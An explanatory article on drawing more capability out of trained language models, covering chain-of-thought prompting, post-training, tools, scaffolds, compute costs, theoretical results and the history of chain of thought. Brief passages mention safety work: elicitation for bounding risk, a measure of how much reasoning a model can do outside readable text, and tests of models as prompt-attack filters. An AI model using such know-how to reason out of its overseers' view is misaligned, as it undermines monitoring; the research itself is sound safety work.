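# Large capability gains from cheap ways of using trained language models: chain-of-thought prompting, instruction tuning, tools and agent scaffolds

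## What it means to draw more out of a trained model

A large language model predicts text by computing a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a passage. Most of the computation in training goes into pretraining, the stage that makes these predictions accurate. Some of the largest improvements in what the models can do came after pretraining and took little computation by comparison. Researchers asked models to write out their reasoning before answering, trained them briefly to follow instructions, connected them to calculators and web browsers, and put them inside programs that call them in a loop until a task is done. This is usually called elicitation, which means getting a trained model to show abilities that its ordinary use does not reveal, whether by changing its input, giving it tools, building a program around it or training it a little further.

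### Training once, using many times

Pretraining starts from a network whose parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, are random. The training program feeds the network text and, at each position, compares the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens with the actual next token. If the model gave that token probability p, the loss is −log₂ p, which is one bit for a probability of one half and ten bits for about one in a thousand. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that this is also the number of bits needed to transmit the token using the model's predictions, so a model that predicts well also compresses well. The program then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The result is a base model, which only continues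 text. It may continue a question with an answer or with more questions, since its training text contained both.

Using the model is called inference. A program feeds in some text, picks a token according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The parameters stay fixed throughout.

Researchers measure computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and distinguish training compute from inference compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* estimates that training takes about three times as much compute per token as inference. Training runs the network forwards to make the prediction and then backwards to work out the adjustments, and the backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward one. Training a model takes far more compute than producing one answer mainly because it processes far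 more tokens. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI in unusual detail. Their 32-billion-parameter model processed 5.5 trillion tokens in its main pretraining stage. Pretraining as a whole took about 47 of the 56 days that led to the first finished version, on up to 1,024 GPUs, and the whole run would cost about $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. By Epoch AI's ratio, a 200-token answer from the same model needs roughly one eighty-billionth of the compute used to train on those 5.5 trillion tokens.

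Olmo 3 is a small project by the standards of the leading companies. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year.

The cost of cheap answers adds up. When OpenAI was generating around 100 billion tokens a day, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's yearly spending on inference was of the same order as its spending on training. But a developer pays for training once and can spread that cost over every user, while someone has to pay for inference for each answer.

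### One problem, four ways

A bakery makes 24 rolls an hour for 5 hours, sells 87 of them, and packs the rest in boxes of 11. How many boxes does it fill? Solving this word problem takes several steps. The bakery makes 120 rolls, has 33 left, and fills 3 boxes. Here are four ways to give this problem to the same pretrained model.

The simplest way to pose the problem is to type it in, followed by the word "Answer". The text the user supplies is called the prompt. A base model then has to produce the number almost immediately, with no room to work out the 120 or the 33. It may well output a plausible wrong number, or go on to invent another exercise about a bakery.

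A user can instead put a few solved problems, called few-shot examples, before the new one. This doesn't change the model's parameters, but it makes an answer in the same form the most likely continuation of the text. If the examples show their intermediate steps, the model will tend to write out steps too. Written reasoning before a final answer is called a chain of thought.

Developers can instead train the model further on thousands of solved word problems. This is called fine-tuning, and it changes the model's parameters, so the model may then solve a problem when given only the question. Post-training means all training after the text-prediction stage. It includes instruction tuning, in which the examples are requests paired with good responses, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and training makes the ones that score well more probable. A reasoning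 model is one that developers have trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought before it answers.

Finally, the model can use a tool. Suppose its output contains a request, in an agreed format, to multiply 24 by 5. An ordinary program outside the model detects the request, runs a calculator, pastes 120 into the text and calls the model again. That outer program is the scaffold, or harness. It supplies the prompts, tools and memory and controls what happens next. When a scaffold runs a model in a loop so that it acts towards a goal over many steps, the combination is a language-model agent. Counting boxes of rolls doesn't require an agent, but the same arrangement can search the web or repair software.

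### Revealing, adding and buying

If the model fails at arithmetic with the bare prompt but succeeds with one of the other methods, the success could have several explanations. The model may already have had the ability, and the method revealed it. Further training may have added an ability it lacked. Or the method may have produced a better answer by using more inference compute, without changing the model.

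Donoway and colleagues observe that a model's score before an intervention can be the same whether an ability is latent or absent, and that more training data can raise the score in both cases. Revealing a latent ability differs from adding a new one in how much information the training has to supply. They propose measuring this by taking the model's loss on each training example just before it trains on that example, subtracting the finished model's average loss on fresh examples, and adding up the differences. If the model only had to learn that the bakery problem called for a worked answer, the gap between the two losses should close after a handful of examples and the total should stay small. Teaching an absent ability takes more information. The distinction also matters for safety, because someone with little money or data might be able to unlock a latent ability.

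Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) quantify the same idea in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. The hypothesis is that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mostly sets the format of its responses. The researchers look for the shortest program, in bits, that reaches a given score on a task. The program can use the model and standard software libraries, which don't count toward its length. Nobody can compute that minimum length, but any program that works gives an upper bound. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems much like the bakery one, their three base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on their own. A program of 4,358 bits, less than 550 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. It's hard to see how anyone could teach arithmetic and reading comprehension in 550 bytes, so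 most of the ability behind that improvement must already have been in the model.

Their results also show the limits of this reading. The same model reached 78.4% with a program of about 150 kilobytes, and much longer programs brought no substantial improvement. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, reached its best score as a base model only with about 6.2 gigabytes of additions. That is roughly the size of the model itself, so it is hard to call this "revealing". Whether a technique reveals or adds can therefore depend on the target score. The Interconnects newsletter post *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* allows for both. It compares post-training to a Formula 1 season, in which teams start with a fixed chassis and engine and gain a great deal from refinements during the year, but it rejects the claim that the gains are superficial and accepts that post-training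 can teach new skills.

Another test is to let the original model try many times. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small base model got wrong when it always took the most probable token, but got right after reinforcement learning. When sampled repeatedly, the base model solved 23.5% of them at one try, 60% within four tries, 91% within sixteen and all 29 within 64. Reinforcement learning had made the model reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. A correct final number doesn't guarantee correct reasoning, so the result at 64 tries slightly overstates the base model's ability. In the same work, a further 2,000 steps of training also raised accuracy under lenient marking from 30.0% to 40.8%. The researchers consider this a modest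 real gain in reasoning, in addition to a much larger effect from learning the answer format.

Researchers still disagree about how far reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model, as *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why the standard method might get stuck. The method learns from the model's own successful attempts, so it has nothing to reinforce on a problem where every attempt fails. The paper argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can overcome this. Its standard of evidence is that the trained model solves problems the base model never solves when both get the same large number of samples.

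In the pass@k results, the base model produced at least one right answer to each of the 29 problems when given 64 attempts per problem, which takes 64 times as much compute as a single attempt. The extra attempts are useful only if something can pick out the right answer. A program can take the most common answer, or developers can train a second model, a verifier, to estimate which solution is correct. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews a 2021 experiment in which a 6-billion-parameter model, with a verifier choosing among 100 candidate solutions, did better on word problems than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model giving one answer.

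Real techniques combine these sources of improvement. A chain of thought can reveal an ability, but it also uses extra tokens to reach the answer. Reinforcement learning can make the rare correct attempt the usual one, which replaces a recurring expense on every answer with a one-time training expense for the developer. It can also make each answer more expensive. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with the philosopher Toby Ord that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from letting models make productive use of longer outputs, which users have to pay for.

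### Five kinds of technique, and what "low-compute" leaves out

Davidson and colleagues sort what they call post-training enhancements into five categories. Each row below applies one category to the bakery problem and gives their cost estimates for one example from the literature.

| Category | On the bakery problem | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining compute | Inference compute per answer |
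|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | The model sends 24 × 5 to a calculator | About 0.1% (a model fine-tuned to use five tools) | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Solved examples with written steps come first | None | Up to 10 times (chain of thought) |
| Scaffolding | A program has the model try, check and retry | None | About 80 times (a coding agent that searches over attempts) |
| Choosing among solutions | The model writes 100 solutions and a verifier picks one | About 0.05% | About 200 times |
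| Data generation | The model trains on worked solutions that a program has checked | About 0.04% (self-written coding puzzles) | Unchanged |

The categories overlap, since many scaffolds also generate several solutions and choose among them. The survey also predates the first reasoning models, which OpenAI released in September 2024. These models combine training on their own attempts with long chains of thought. The survey's data category includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that a predictor of human preferences scores highly.

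"Low-compute" here means using little compute relative to pretraining. In the survey, the one-time compute for a technique was typically below 1% of pretraining compute, though fine-tuning on a large collection of scientific papers took about 10%. Most of the techniques helped as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute, or about a year of growth at the frontier. The proportions look similar in complete training budgets. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports roughly 250,000 GPU-hours for training the model of that name, of which pretraining took about 235,000 and post-training about 4,000.

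That comparison leaves out several costs. One, shown in the table, is that a method that needs no training can make each answer a hundred times more expensive. This matters much more to a company with millions of users than to someone who only wants to demonstrate a capability once. In February 2026 Epoch AI estimated, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability was falling by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would be offset in two to three years. Developers evidently consider the extra expense worthwhile, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the scaling of inference compute as widespread among them.

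Post-training has also grown. After the first release of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues continued their best reinforcement learning run for 21 days on 224 GPUs. By their figures, this took about 11% as much GPU time as pretraining, which is not negligible.

Finding a technique also costs money. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final training runs of released models accounted for only 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. A technique that costs almost nothing to apply may have taken many failed runs to find, and a competitor who hears about it can skip most of them. Davidson and colleagues' estimates also leave out human labour. One verifier in their survey needed labels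 for 800,000 reasoning steps, which at five seconds a label is over a thousand hours of work.

Because these techniques are so cheap to apply, the idea may have been the only thing missing. In that case, existing models were capable of much more than people were getting from them, a gap known as an overhang, and anyone who had thought of the technique a year or two earlier could have had the gains then. But Davidson and colleagues note that many enhancements work only once models are large enough, so the ideas behind them would not have helped before such models existed.

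The other puzzle is why so many of the people who worked on these techniques were safety researchers. Part of the answer may be that risk assessment involves elicitation, which Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines as a procedure that uses familiar methods (prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning) to put an upper bound on how well a model might perform in deployment. An evaluator who tried only the bare prompt might conclude that the model couldn't solve the bakery problem, and so underestimate what its users could do with it. Safety researchers therefore have a reason to become good at drawing out abilities, but it's unclear whether this motive was behind the best-known techniques or whether safety researchers happened to work where the largest models were.

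## How chain-of-thought prompting works and how much it adds

A chain-of-thought prompt is a few-shot prompt whose solved examples include the intermediate steps. The table compares shortened versions of a standard prompt and a chain-of-thought prompt, using an example problem from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022).

| | Standard prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
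|---|---|---|
| Question in the solved example | Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many has he now? | The same |
| Answer in the solved example | The answer is 11. | Roger had 5. Two cans of 3 make 6 more. 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11. |
| New question | A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6. How many does it have? | The same |
| Model's output | The answer is 27. | It had 23 and used 20, which leaves 3. 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9. |

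### The gains of 2022

Wei and colleagues at Google wrote eight examples of this kind by hand and used them for almost every set of word problems they tried. Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, solved 18% of the GSM8K word problems with the standard prompt and 57% with the chain-of-thought prompt. The previous best result was 55%, from a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that other researchers had fine-tuned and paired with a verifier.

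Two co-authors wrote their own reasoning for the same eight example problems, and although the scores varied, every version beat the standard prompt by a wide margin. The gain depended more on the difficulty of the problems than on the wording of the examples. Accuracy on GSM8K more than doubled for the largest GPT and PaLM models, but the gain was tiny or negative on problems that take a single step. Small models did not benefit from chain-of-thought prompting.

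Also in 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues tried chain-of-thought prompting without examples in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They put "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, then added a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" and ran the model again to get a number. With a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier set of multi-step problems. On GSM8K, this was most of the gain that the same model got from eight handwritten examples with reasoning, which brought it to 48.7%. Eight examples without reasoning brought it to only 15.6%.

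They also compared sixteen phrasings on MultiArith. "Let's think" alone gave 57.5% accuracy. "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5%, both close to the score with no added phrase. Phrases that encouraged the model to write out steps helped, though by different amounts, so the famous sentence isn't the only one that works.

Some of the other gains in the same paper are less reliable because they depend on the wording of the baseline prompt. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need some background knowledge, the step-by-step prompt seemed to raise accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%. With a plainer request for the answer, the baseline scored 54.3% and the step-by-step version 52.3%. The arithmetic gains were almost as large after the same change.

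### Small errors multiply

One possible explanation for these gains is that writing out the steps makes each one slightly more reliable. Suppose a problem takes n steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, errors are independent, and any error makes the answer wrong. The model then solves the problem with probability pⁿ. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the success rate from about 59% to 95% on a five-step problem, and from 12% to 82% on a twenty-step problem. A slight improvement per step would therefore have a large effect on long problems and a small effect on one-step problems, which is the pattern in Wei and colleagues' results.

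The value of p might rise because small questions like "24 × 5 =" appear throughout the training text, whereas the model has probably never seen a particular bakery problem paired with its final count of boxes.

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) provides data for checking the formula, from an experiment that cost less than $5 in computing. Three open models answered 800 GSM8K problems both directly, with a 32-token limit that left no room for working, and with written steps. Kurtulush sorted the problems by the number of calculations in their solutions. These are the results for the largest model, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters.

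| Calculations needed | Problems | Correct when answering directly | Correct with written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2–3 | 444 | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 294 | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 14 | 7.1% | 92.9% |

For problems with four or more calculations, the direct answers fit a p of about 0.7 and the answers with written steps fit a p of 0.98 or 0.99. The formula fails on one-step problems, where a p of 0.7 would mean 70% accuracy for direct answers. The model got 54%, no better than on problems with two or three steps. The step counts are rough, and reading the story correctly is presumably a step as well. The formula is a useful but rough guide to how steeply accuracy falls with length.

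Memorised answers don't explain the gap between the last two columns. When Kurtulush repeated the test on versions of the problems with different names and numbers, written steps still added 60 to 65 percentage points for all three models.

The mistakes also partly fit this account. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that had led LaMDA, an older Google model, to a wrong answer. In 46% of them, the reasoning was right except for a minor error, such as a slip in arithmetic or one missing step, which is the kind of failure pⁿ describes. In the other 54%, the model misread the problem or its reasoning was incoherent, and more reliable arithmetic would not have fixed the answer. The formula also assumes that mistakes are never corrected. A model that corrects its mistakes along the way can do better than pⁿ, and later reasoning models often do this.

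### Written steps as working memory

Error multiplication explains why a small rise in p helps so much, but it does little to explain what stops a model from doing the same steps without writing them out. A second explanation is based on how transformers, the networks behind nearly all large language models, compute.

A transformer is a stack of layers. At each position in the text, a layer can use what the layers below it have computed at that position and at earlier ones, so information only moves up the stack. The Qwen model in the table has 64 layers, so the chain of operations that leads to the next token can be at most 64 layers long, however hard the question is. A longer prompt lets the model do more work in parallel, but it doesn't lengthen that chain.

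Writing a token gets around the limit. The program feeds the token back in at the bottom of the stack, so the first layer can now use a result from the top one. If the model writes "120", every later calculation can start from 120. A chain of thought of 100 tokens allows up to 100 successive passes through the 64 layers, and the text serves as working memory between them. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on a definition from Google DeepMind to measure the longest calculation a model can do between readable tokens, in order to estimate how much reasoning could happen where nobody can read it.

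Wei and colleagues ran three controls that bear on this account. In one, the prompt led the model to print a row of dots before the answer, one for each character in the equation it needed. The model did about as well as with the standard prompt, which suggests that extra tokens are not enough on their own. The serial account can explain this, since a dot carries no result from one pass to the next.

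In another control, the examples gave the reasoning after the answer. This didn't help either, which counts against the idea that worked examples merely help the model use relevant knowledge it already has. In the last control, the model wrote only an equation before answering. This helped on problems with one or two steps but did little for GSM8K, where turning the story into an equation is a large part of solving the problem.

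Akyürek and Akyürek (2022), in *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, tested which parts of a written procedure mattered. They asked a GPT-3 model to add numbers with commas between the digits, an unfamiliar format in which ordinary solved examples failed completely. Examples that worked column by column helped a great deal, mainly because they wrote down each digit of the result and each carry. Adding "Let's think step-by-step" had no effect on this task. With numbers in their usual format, the written procedure brought no benefit, and the model did better by answering directly than it ever did with the commas. These results suggest that written steps help when they record a value the model would otherwise lose, and help less when the model already has a good way to answer directly.

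It is still hard to separate the effect of the written intermediate results from that of the extra computation. Kurtulush concedes that the 2026 experiment can't do so, since a model that writes steps also uses more inference compute. The test in which models wrote dots instead of steps is the best evidence that the content matters, but it covered only two models, both from 2022.

### What the theorems prove

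Theorists have formalized the serial account. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied the task of evaluating arithmetic expressions with brackets. They used arithmetic modulo a prime, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so that every number fit in a single token.

They proved that for any fixed number of layers, there is some length of expression at which no transformer can answer every expression correctly without writing out steps, even if its width grows as fast as any polynomial in that length. When steps are allowed, for any maximum length there is a five-layer transformer that writes out a correct solution line by line, and it need not be wider for long expressions than for short ones. They proved a similar pair of results for systems of linear equations, with four layers. They also showed that written steps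 allow a transformer of fixed size to carry out dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by solving smaller ones in order and reusing the results.

The negative result comes from circuit complexity, which classifies problems by the circuits that can solve them. TC⁰ is the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input grows, with a polynomial number of gates that can take majority votes. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve problems outside TC⁰ if its internal numbers have only about log n bits for an input of length n. Evaluating expressions is at least as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class whose circuits may get deeper in proportion to log n. The proof assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, which complexity theorists widely believe.

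In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) show how the problems a transformer can solve depend on how the number of steps grows with the input length n. About log n steps add almost nothing, and a transformer still can't determine whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets. About n steps are enough to imitate any finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols one at a time and updates one of a fixed number of states. Such a machine can track the order of five cups through a long series of swaps, and a transformer that answers at once can't do all tasks of this kind. When the number of steps may grow as any polynomial in n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. The claims about what transformers can't do again depend on standard conjectures,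 and the constructions need a slight generalisation of the usual architecture. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a related result, by Li and colleagues, for networks whose numbers have a fixed number of bits.

The positive results all prove only that some setting of the parameters would work, and Merrill and Sabharwal point out that training may not find it. Feng and colleagues tested this by training small transformers on four tasks, including arithmetic and linear equations, with a million examples of each. Three-layer networks became almost perfect when the examples included the steps, while networks with up to five layers that were trained only on the answers mostly stayed below 60%. A network trained on expressions with up to 15 operations also did well on those with 16 to 18. But training a network on a million worked examples of one task is very different from giving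 a general model eight examples in its prompt. The paper leaves open how a prompt triggers the reasoning, why the benefit depends on model size, and how models could learn to reason this way from few demonstrations.

The theorems also concern what happens as inputs grow without limit, whereas grade-school problems are short. Chen, Peng and Wu prove, without any unproved assumption, that a transformer answering directly will fail at a certain kind of chained lookup once the prompt is long enough. Kurtulush calculates that, for the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, this guarantee begins only when the number of tokens in the prompt has more than 10³⁴ digits. Nothing in the mathematics prevents a network with 28 layers from doing five small calculations in a row. The theorems identify the right sort of bottleneck, but models struggle with far shorter inputs than the theorems require, presumably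 because training hasn't taught their layers to do those calculations one after another.

### Tasks that gain little

If written steps help by breaking up a long calculation, they should do little for questions that don't need one. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *To CoT or not to CoT?* by searching 4,642 conference papers. They found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers, in 1,218 experiments. The average gain from chain of thought was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy rose from 56.1% to 56.8%.

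They then tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same division. Chain-of-thought prompting raised scores by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K, but by almost nothing on questions about common sense and reading comprehension. One such question was where on a river you can catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day. Answering "a waterfall" depends on thinking of the right place rather than working through steps. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output.

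Sprague and colleagues split mathematics and logic problems into planning, such as turning a story into equations, and execution. Chain of thought mostly helped with carrying out the plan, and even there an external solver did better.

More recent measurements show the same broad division, but also some tasks on which written steps lower accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared answering directly with answering in written steps on 25 tasks, using two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Written steps raised the models' average scores by 23 and 25 points, but used about 200 tokens per question instead of one. They made both models worse at recommending films and at a task about humorous misspellings of names. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) found that written steps can also lower accuracy when the task is to perceive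 something in an image.

*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) tested Gemini, Claude and GPT models as filters for malicious prompts. All of them classified the prompts better with their built-in reasoning off, although the test allowed only a little reasoning when it was on. Both of these papers suggest that unnecessary steps make results worse. That would be the pⁿ argument in reverse, since writing five steps for a one-step task adds four chances to make a mistake.

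Kurtulush found, but did not explain, a loss that neither account predicts. On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, explaining before answering lowered the smaller Qwen model's score from 74.4% to 45.7% but raised the larger one's from 62.2% to 85.4%.

### Models that reason unasked

By 2025, prompting a model to think step by step had lost much of its value, even on tasks where reasoning helps. In *Prompting Science Report 2*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested the prompt on 198 graduate-level science questions, asking each one 25 times. In models without built-in reasoning, it raised the average score slightly but made answers more variable, so models sometimes missed questions they otherwise answered correctly. In reasoning models, the benefit was marginal and answers took 20–80% longer. *Prompt Engineering, Summer 2026* (2026), a newsletter article, reports gains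 of 2.9% for OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini and 3.1% for its o4-mini.

These results differ so much from the large gains that Kurtulush measured a year later on older models because the two studies made different comparisons. The Wharton researchers varied whether the prompt asked for reasoning, while Kurtulush kept the model from writing out its reasoning in the direct-answer condition by cutting answers off at 32 tokens. Sprague and colleagues noted in 2024 that ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 already wrote out steps by default when given a reasoning problem. Asking such a model to think step by step mostly requests what it would do anyway, but preventing it from writing steps sharply lowers its accuracy. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, the two open models solved 85% and 90% of GSM8K problems with steps and 9% and 20% without, gaps nearly twice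 as large as PaLM's in 2022.

Developers have since replaced chain-of-thought prompts with training and a setting for reasoning effort. Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (2026) describes reasoning as a standard part of new model releases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, released in July 2026, each have five or six levels of reasoning effort.

On the Intelligence Index, which the company Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 71 with reasoning on and 55 with it off. It used 160 million tokens to complete the tests with reasoning and 7.4 million without, so the 16-point gain took more than twenty times as much text.

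Chain-of-thought prompting still works when a model's built-in reasoning is turned off. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol this way on problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students. The model solved 39.4% of the problems without the prompt and 60.6% when asked to reason step by step in its visible answer. Wei and colleagues and Kojima and colleagues used similar methods in 2022, with far weaker models and far easier problems.

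Increasing reasoning beyond a model's default amount helps less reliably. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov, Petrov and Baygeldin, 2026) tested coding agents on 20 feature requests for a web application, first at each model's default effort and then at the maximum. The score for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rose from 35% to 53%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 stayed at 32% and Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 28% to 23%. Across all the models, the runs at maximum effort took about twice as long and cost about $4,100, compared with $2,250 at the default settings.

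## Whether chain of thought waited for an idea or for larger models

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, but Wei and colleagues' paper on chain-of-thought prompting appeared only in January 2022. The evidence suggests that the delay arose partly because researchers overlooked a large gain and partly because the technique worked better on later models. People found the idea within two months of GPT-3's announcement, but it became famous through results on models that were better than the GPT-3 of 2020.

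### The idea before it had a name

Researchers were training networks to write out their working before large language models existed. In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017), Ling, Yogatama and colleagues collected about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems with written explanations and trained a network to produce an explanation before choosing its answer. They had to train on the explanations because no model at that time could learn to do this from a few examples in a prompt.

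Safety researchers had a version of the idea too. Paul Christiano, who led research on aligning language models at OpenAI until early 2021, proposed a scheme in 2016 for models to solve harder problems by dividing them into parts and reasoning in writing. He wrote in 2023 that people at OpenAI discussed chain of thought before the company trained GPT-3, and that the idea appeared in public several times, independently, within two months of the model's release.

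The public record largely supports the second claim. In June 2020 OpenAI began giving selected users access to GPT-3 through an online service. Many others reached it through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game with a paid setting called Dragon that ran on GPT-3. According to *NN Inner Monologue*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, users of both found in July that the model failed at most simple arithmetic, but that they could get the right answer by writing a scene in which a character worked through the problem step by step. Gwern dates two of the Twitter posts about this, by a user called KaryoKleptid, to 17 July. In one of them, the model checked candidate answers in a loop. Another user reported on the forum Hacker News in 2020 that it helped to have GPT-3 add an "internal monologue" in parentheses.

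The results were unreliable. *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, a LessWrong post from that summer, describes an attempt to make Dragon add a list of numbers. One copy of the model took the first number off the list, another added it to a running total, and the author carried the results between them. This produced the correct sum of 9, 3, 4 and 5, after the author twice asked for a new reply because the model hadn't answered. But when the author told the model that it had forgotten to carry in 455 + 38, its reply claimed to have fixed the mistake but gave 483 instead of 493. The author nearly gave up several times while looking for prompts that worked. One reader pasted the same opening question into Dragon and got nothing comparable, and another had trouble reproducing the results.

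Over the next year the idea appeared in research papers. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) recommended phrases such as "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", which is close to the sentence Kojima and colleagues made famous in 2022. In October 2021, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GSM8K in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* and trained GPT-3 models on solutions that people had written out in full. In November, *Show Your Work* by Nye, Andreassen and colleagues described how they had taught models to record intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before answering.

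In *Language Models Perform Reasoning via Chain of Thought*, Wei and Zhou (2022) describe their advance as using prompting to achieve what earlier researchers had achieved by fine-tuning. The AI Dungeon players had already done that, but without a benchmark, a control or a second model for comparison. Wei and colleagues supplied all three, turning a collection of anecdotes into a measured effect that other researchers could check.

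### A model that people underestimated

It is easy to argue that chain of thought waited only for an idea. Matuschak notes in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that the GPT-3 paper came out 19 months before the chain-of-thought paper, and concludes that people took a year and a half to learn how capable a publicly released model was. To him, this suggests that developers may not be able to reliably evaluate a model's capabilities before release.

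Other results from the same period make such an oversight plausible. On 17 July 2020, the date of KaryoKleptid's posts, Gwern (2020) warned GPT-3 users that a bad output can't prove the model lacks some knowledge, although a good output can prove it has it. In Gwern's experience, nearly every failure went away with a better prompt or better settings. Gwern's *GPT 3* gives examples in which OpenAI's own tests underestimated the model. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the GPT-3 paper reported accuracy below chance, and users later exceeded 70% by rewriting the prompt. Reynolds and McDonell found that for translating French, a two-line format with no examples beat the ten-example prompt in OpenAI's paper, apparently because the model continued the examples as if they were a story.

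The people who built GPT-3 misjudged it on translation, so they could easily have missed a technique for arithmetic. According to Christiano, they had at least talked about the technique, which makes it more striking that the GPT-3 paper tested arithmetic without written steps.

But KaryoKleptid's posts came less than two months after OpenAI announced the model, and the idea was public for the other 18 of Matuschak's 19 months. The 19 months therefore don't measure how long it took to discover the technique. This weakens the claim that nobody knew, but not his point about evaluation, since players of a game found within weeks something that the developer's published tests had left out.

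Kojima and colleagues compared prompt phrasings on MultiArith, including a sentence that Reynolds and McDonell had published in early 2021. That sentence gave 72.2% accuracy, against 78.7% for "Let's think step by step". Wording already in print therefore gave most of the gain that drew attention in 2022, so the lack of a better phrasing had held people back very little. However, the test used a new model, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further and released in 2022.

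### What model size changed

The opposing case is that a good prompt is useless without a model that can follow it. Wei and colleagues tested several sizes of each model family on GSM8K and found that chain-of-thought prompting helped only the larger ones.

| Model | Parameters | Standard prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7% | 8.2% |
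| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3, trained on instructions | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3, trained on instructions | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

Wei and Zhou summarise this as a benefit that appears at around 100 billion parameters, and Gwern puts the threshold above 80 billion. GPT-2, the largest model OpenAI had released before GPT-3, had 1.5 billion. On these figures, nobody could have benefited much from chain-of-thought prompting before the middle of 2020, however they worded the prompt.

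The table doesn't support a precise size threshold, though. PaLM with 62 billion parameters tripled its score, while LaMDA, with more than twice as many parameters, reached only half of PaLM's result. Something besides size must matter, presumably the training data. The larger GPT-3 model in the table is also not the one people used in 2020. OpenAI had since trained it to follow instructions, and the version Wei and colleagues used also drew on a model trained on large amounts of computer code. When Kojima and colleagues tried "Let's think step by step" on the original GPT-3, it helped the largest version, but accuracy on MultiArith stayed far below the newer model's. So although the original GPT-3 had been public for 19 months, the model behind GPT-3's best-known chain-of-thought results was only a few months old.

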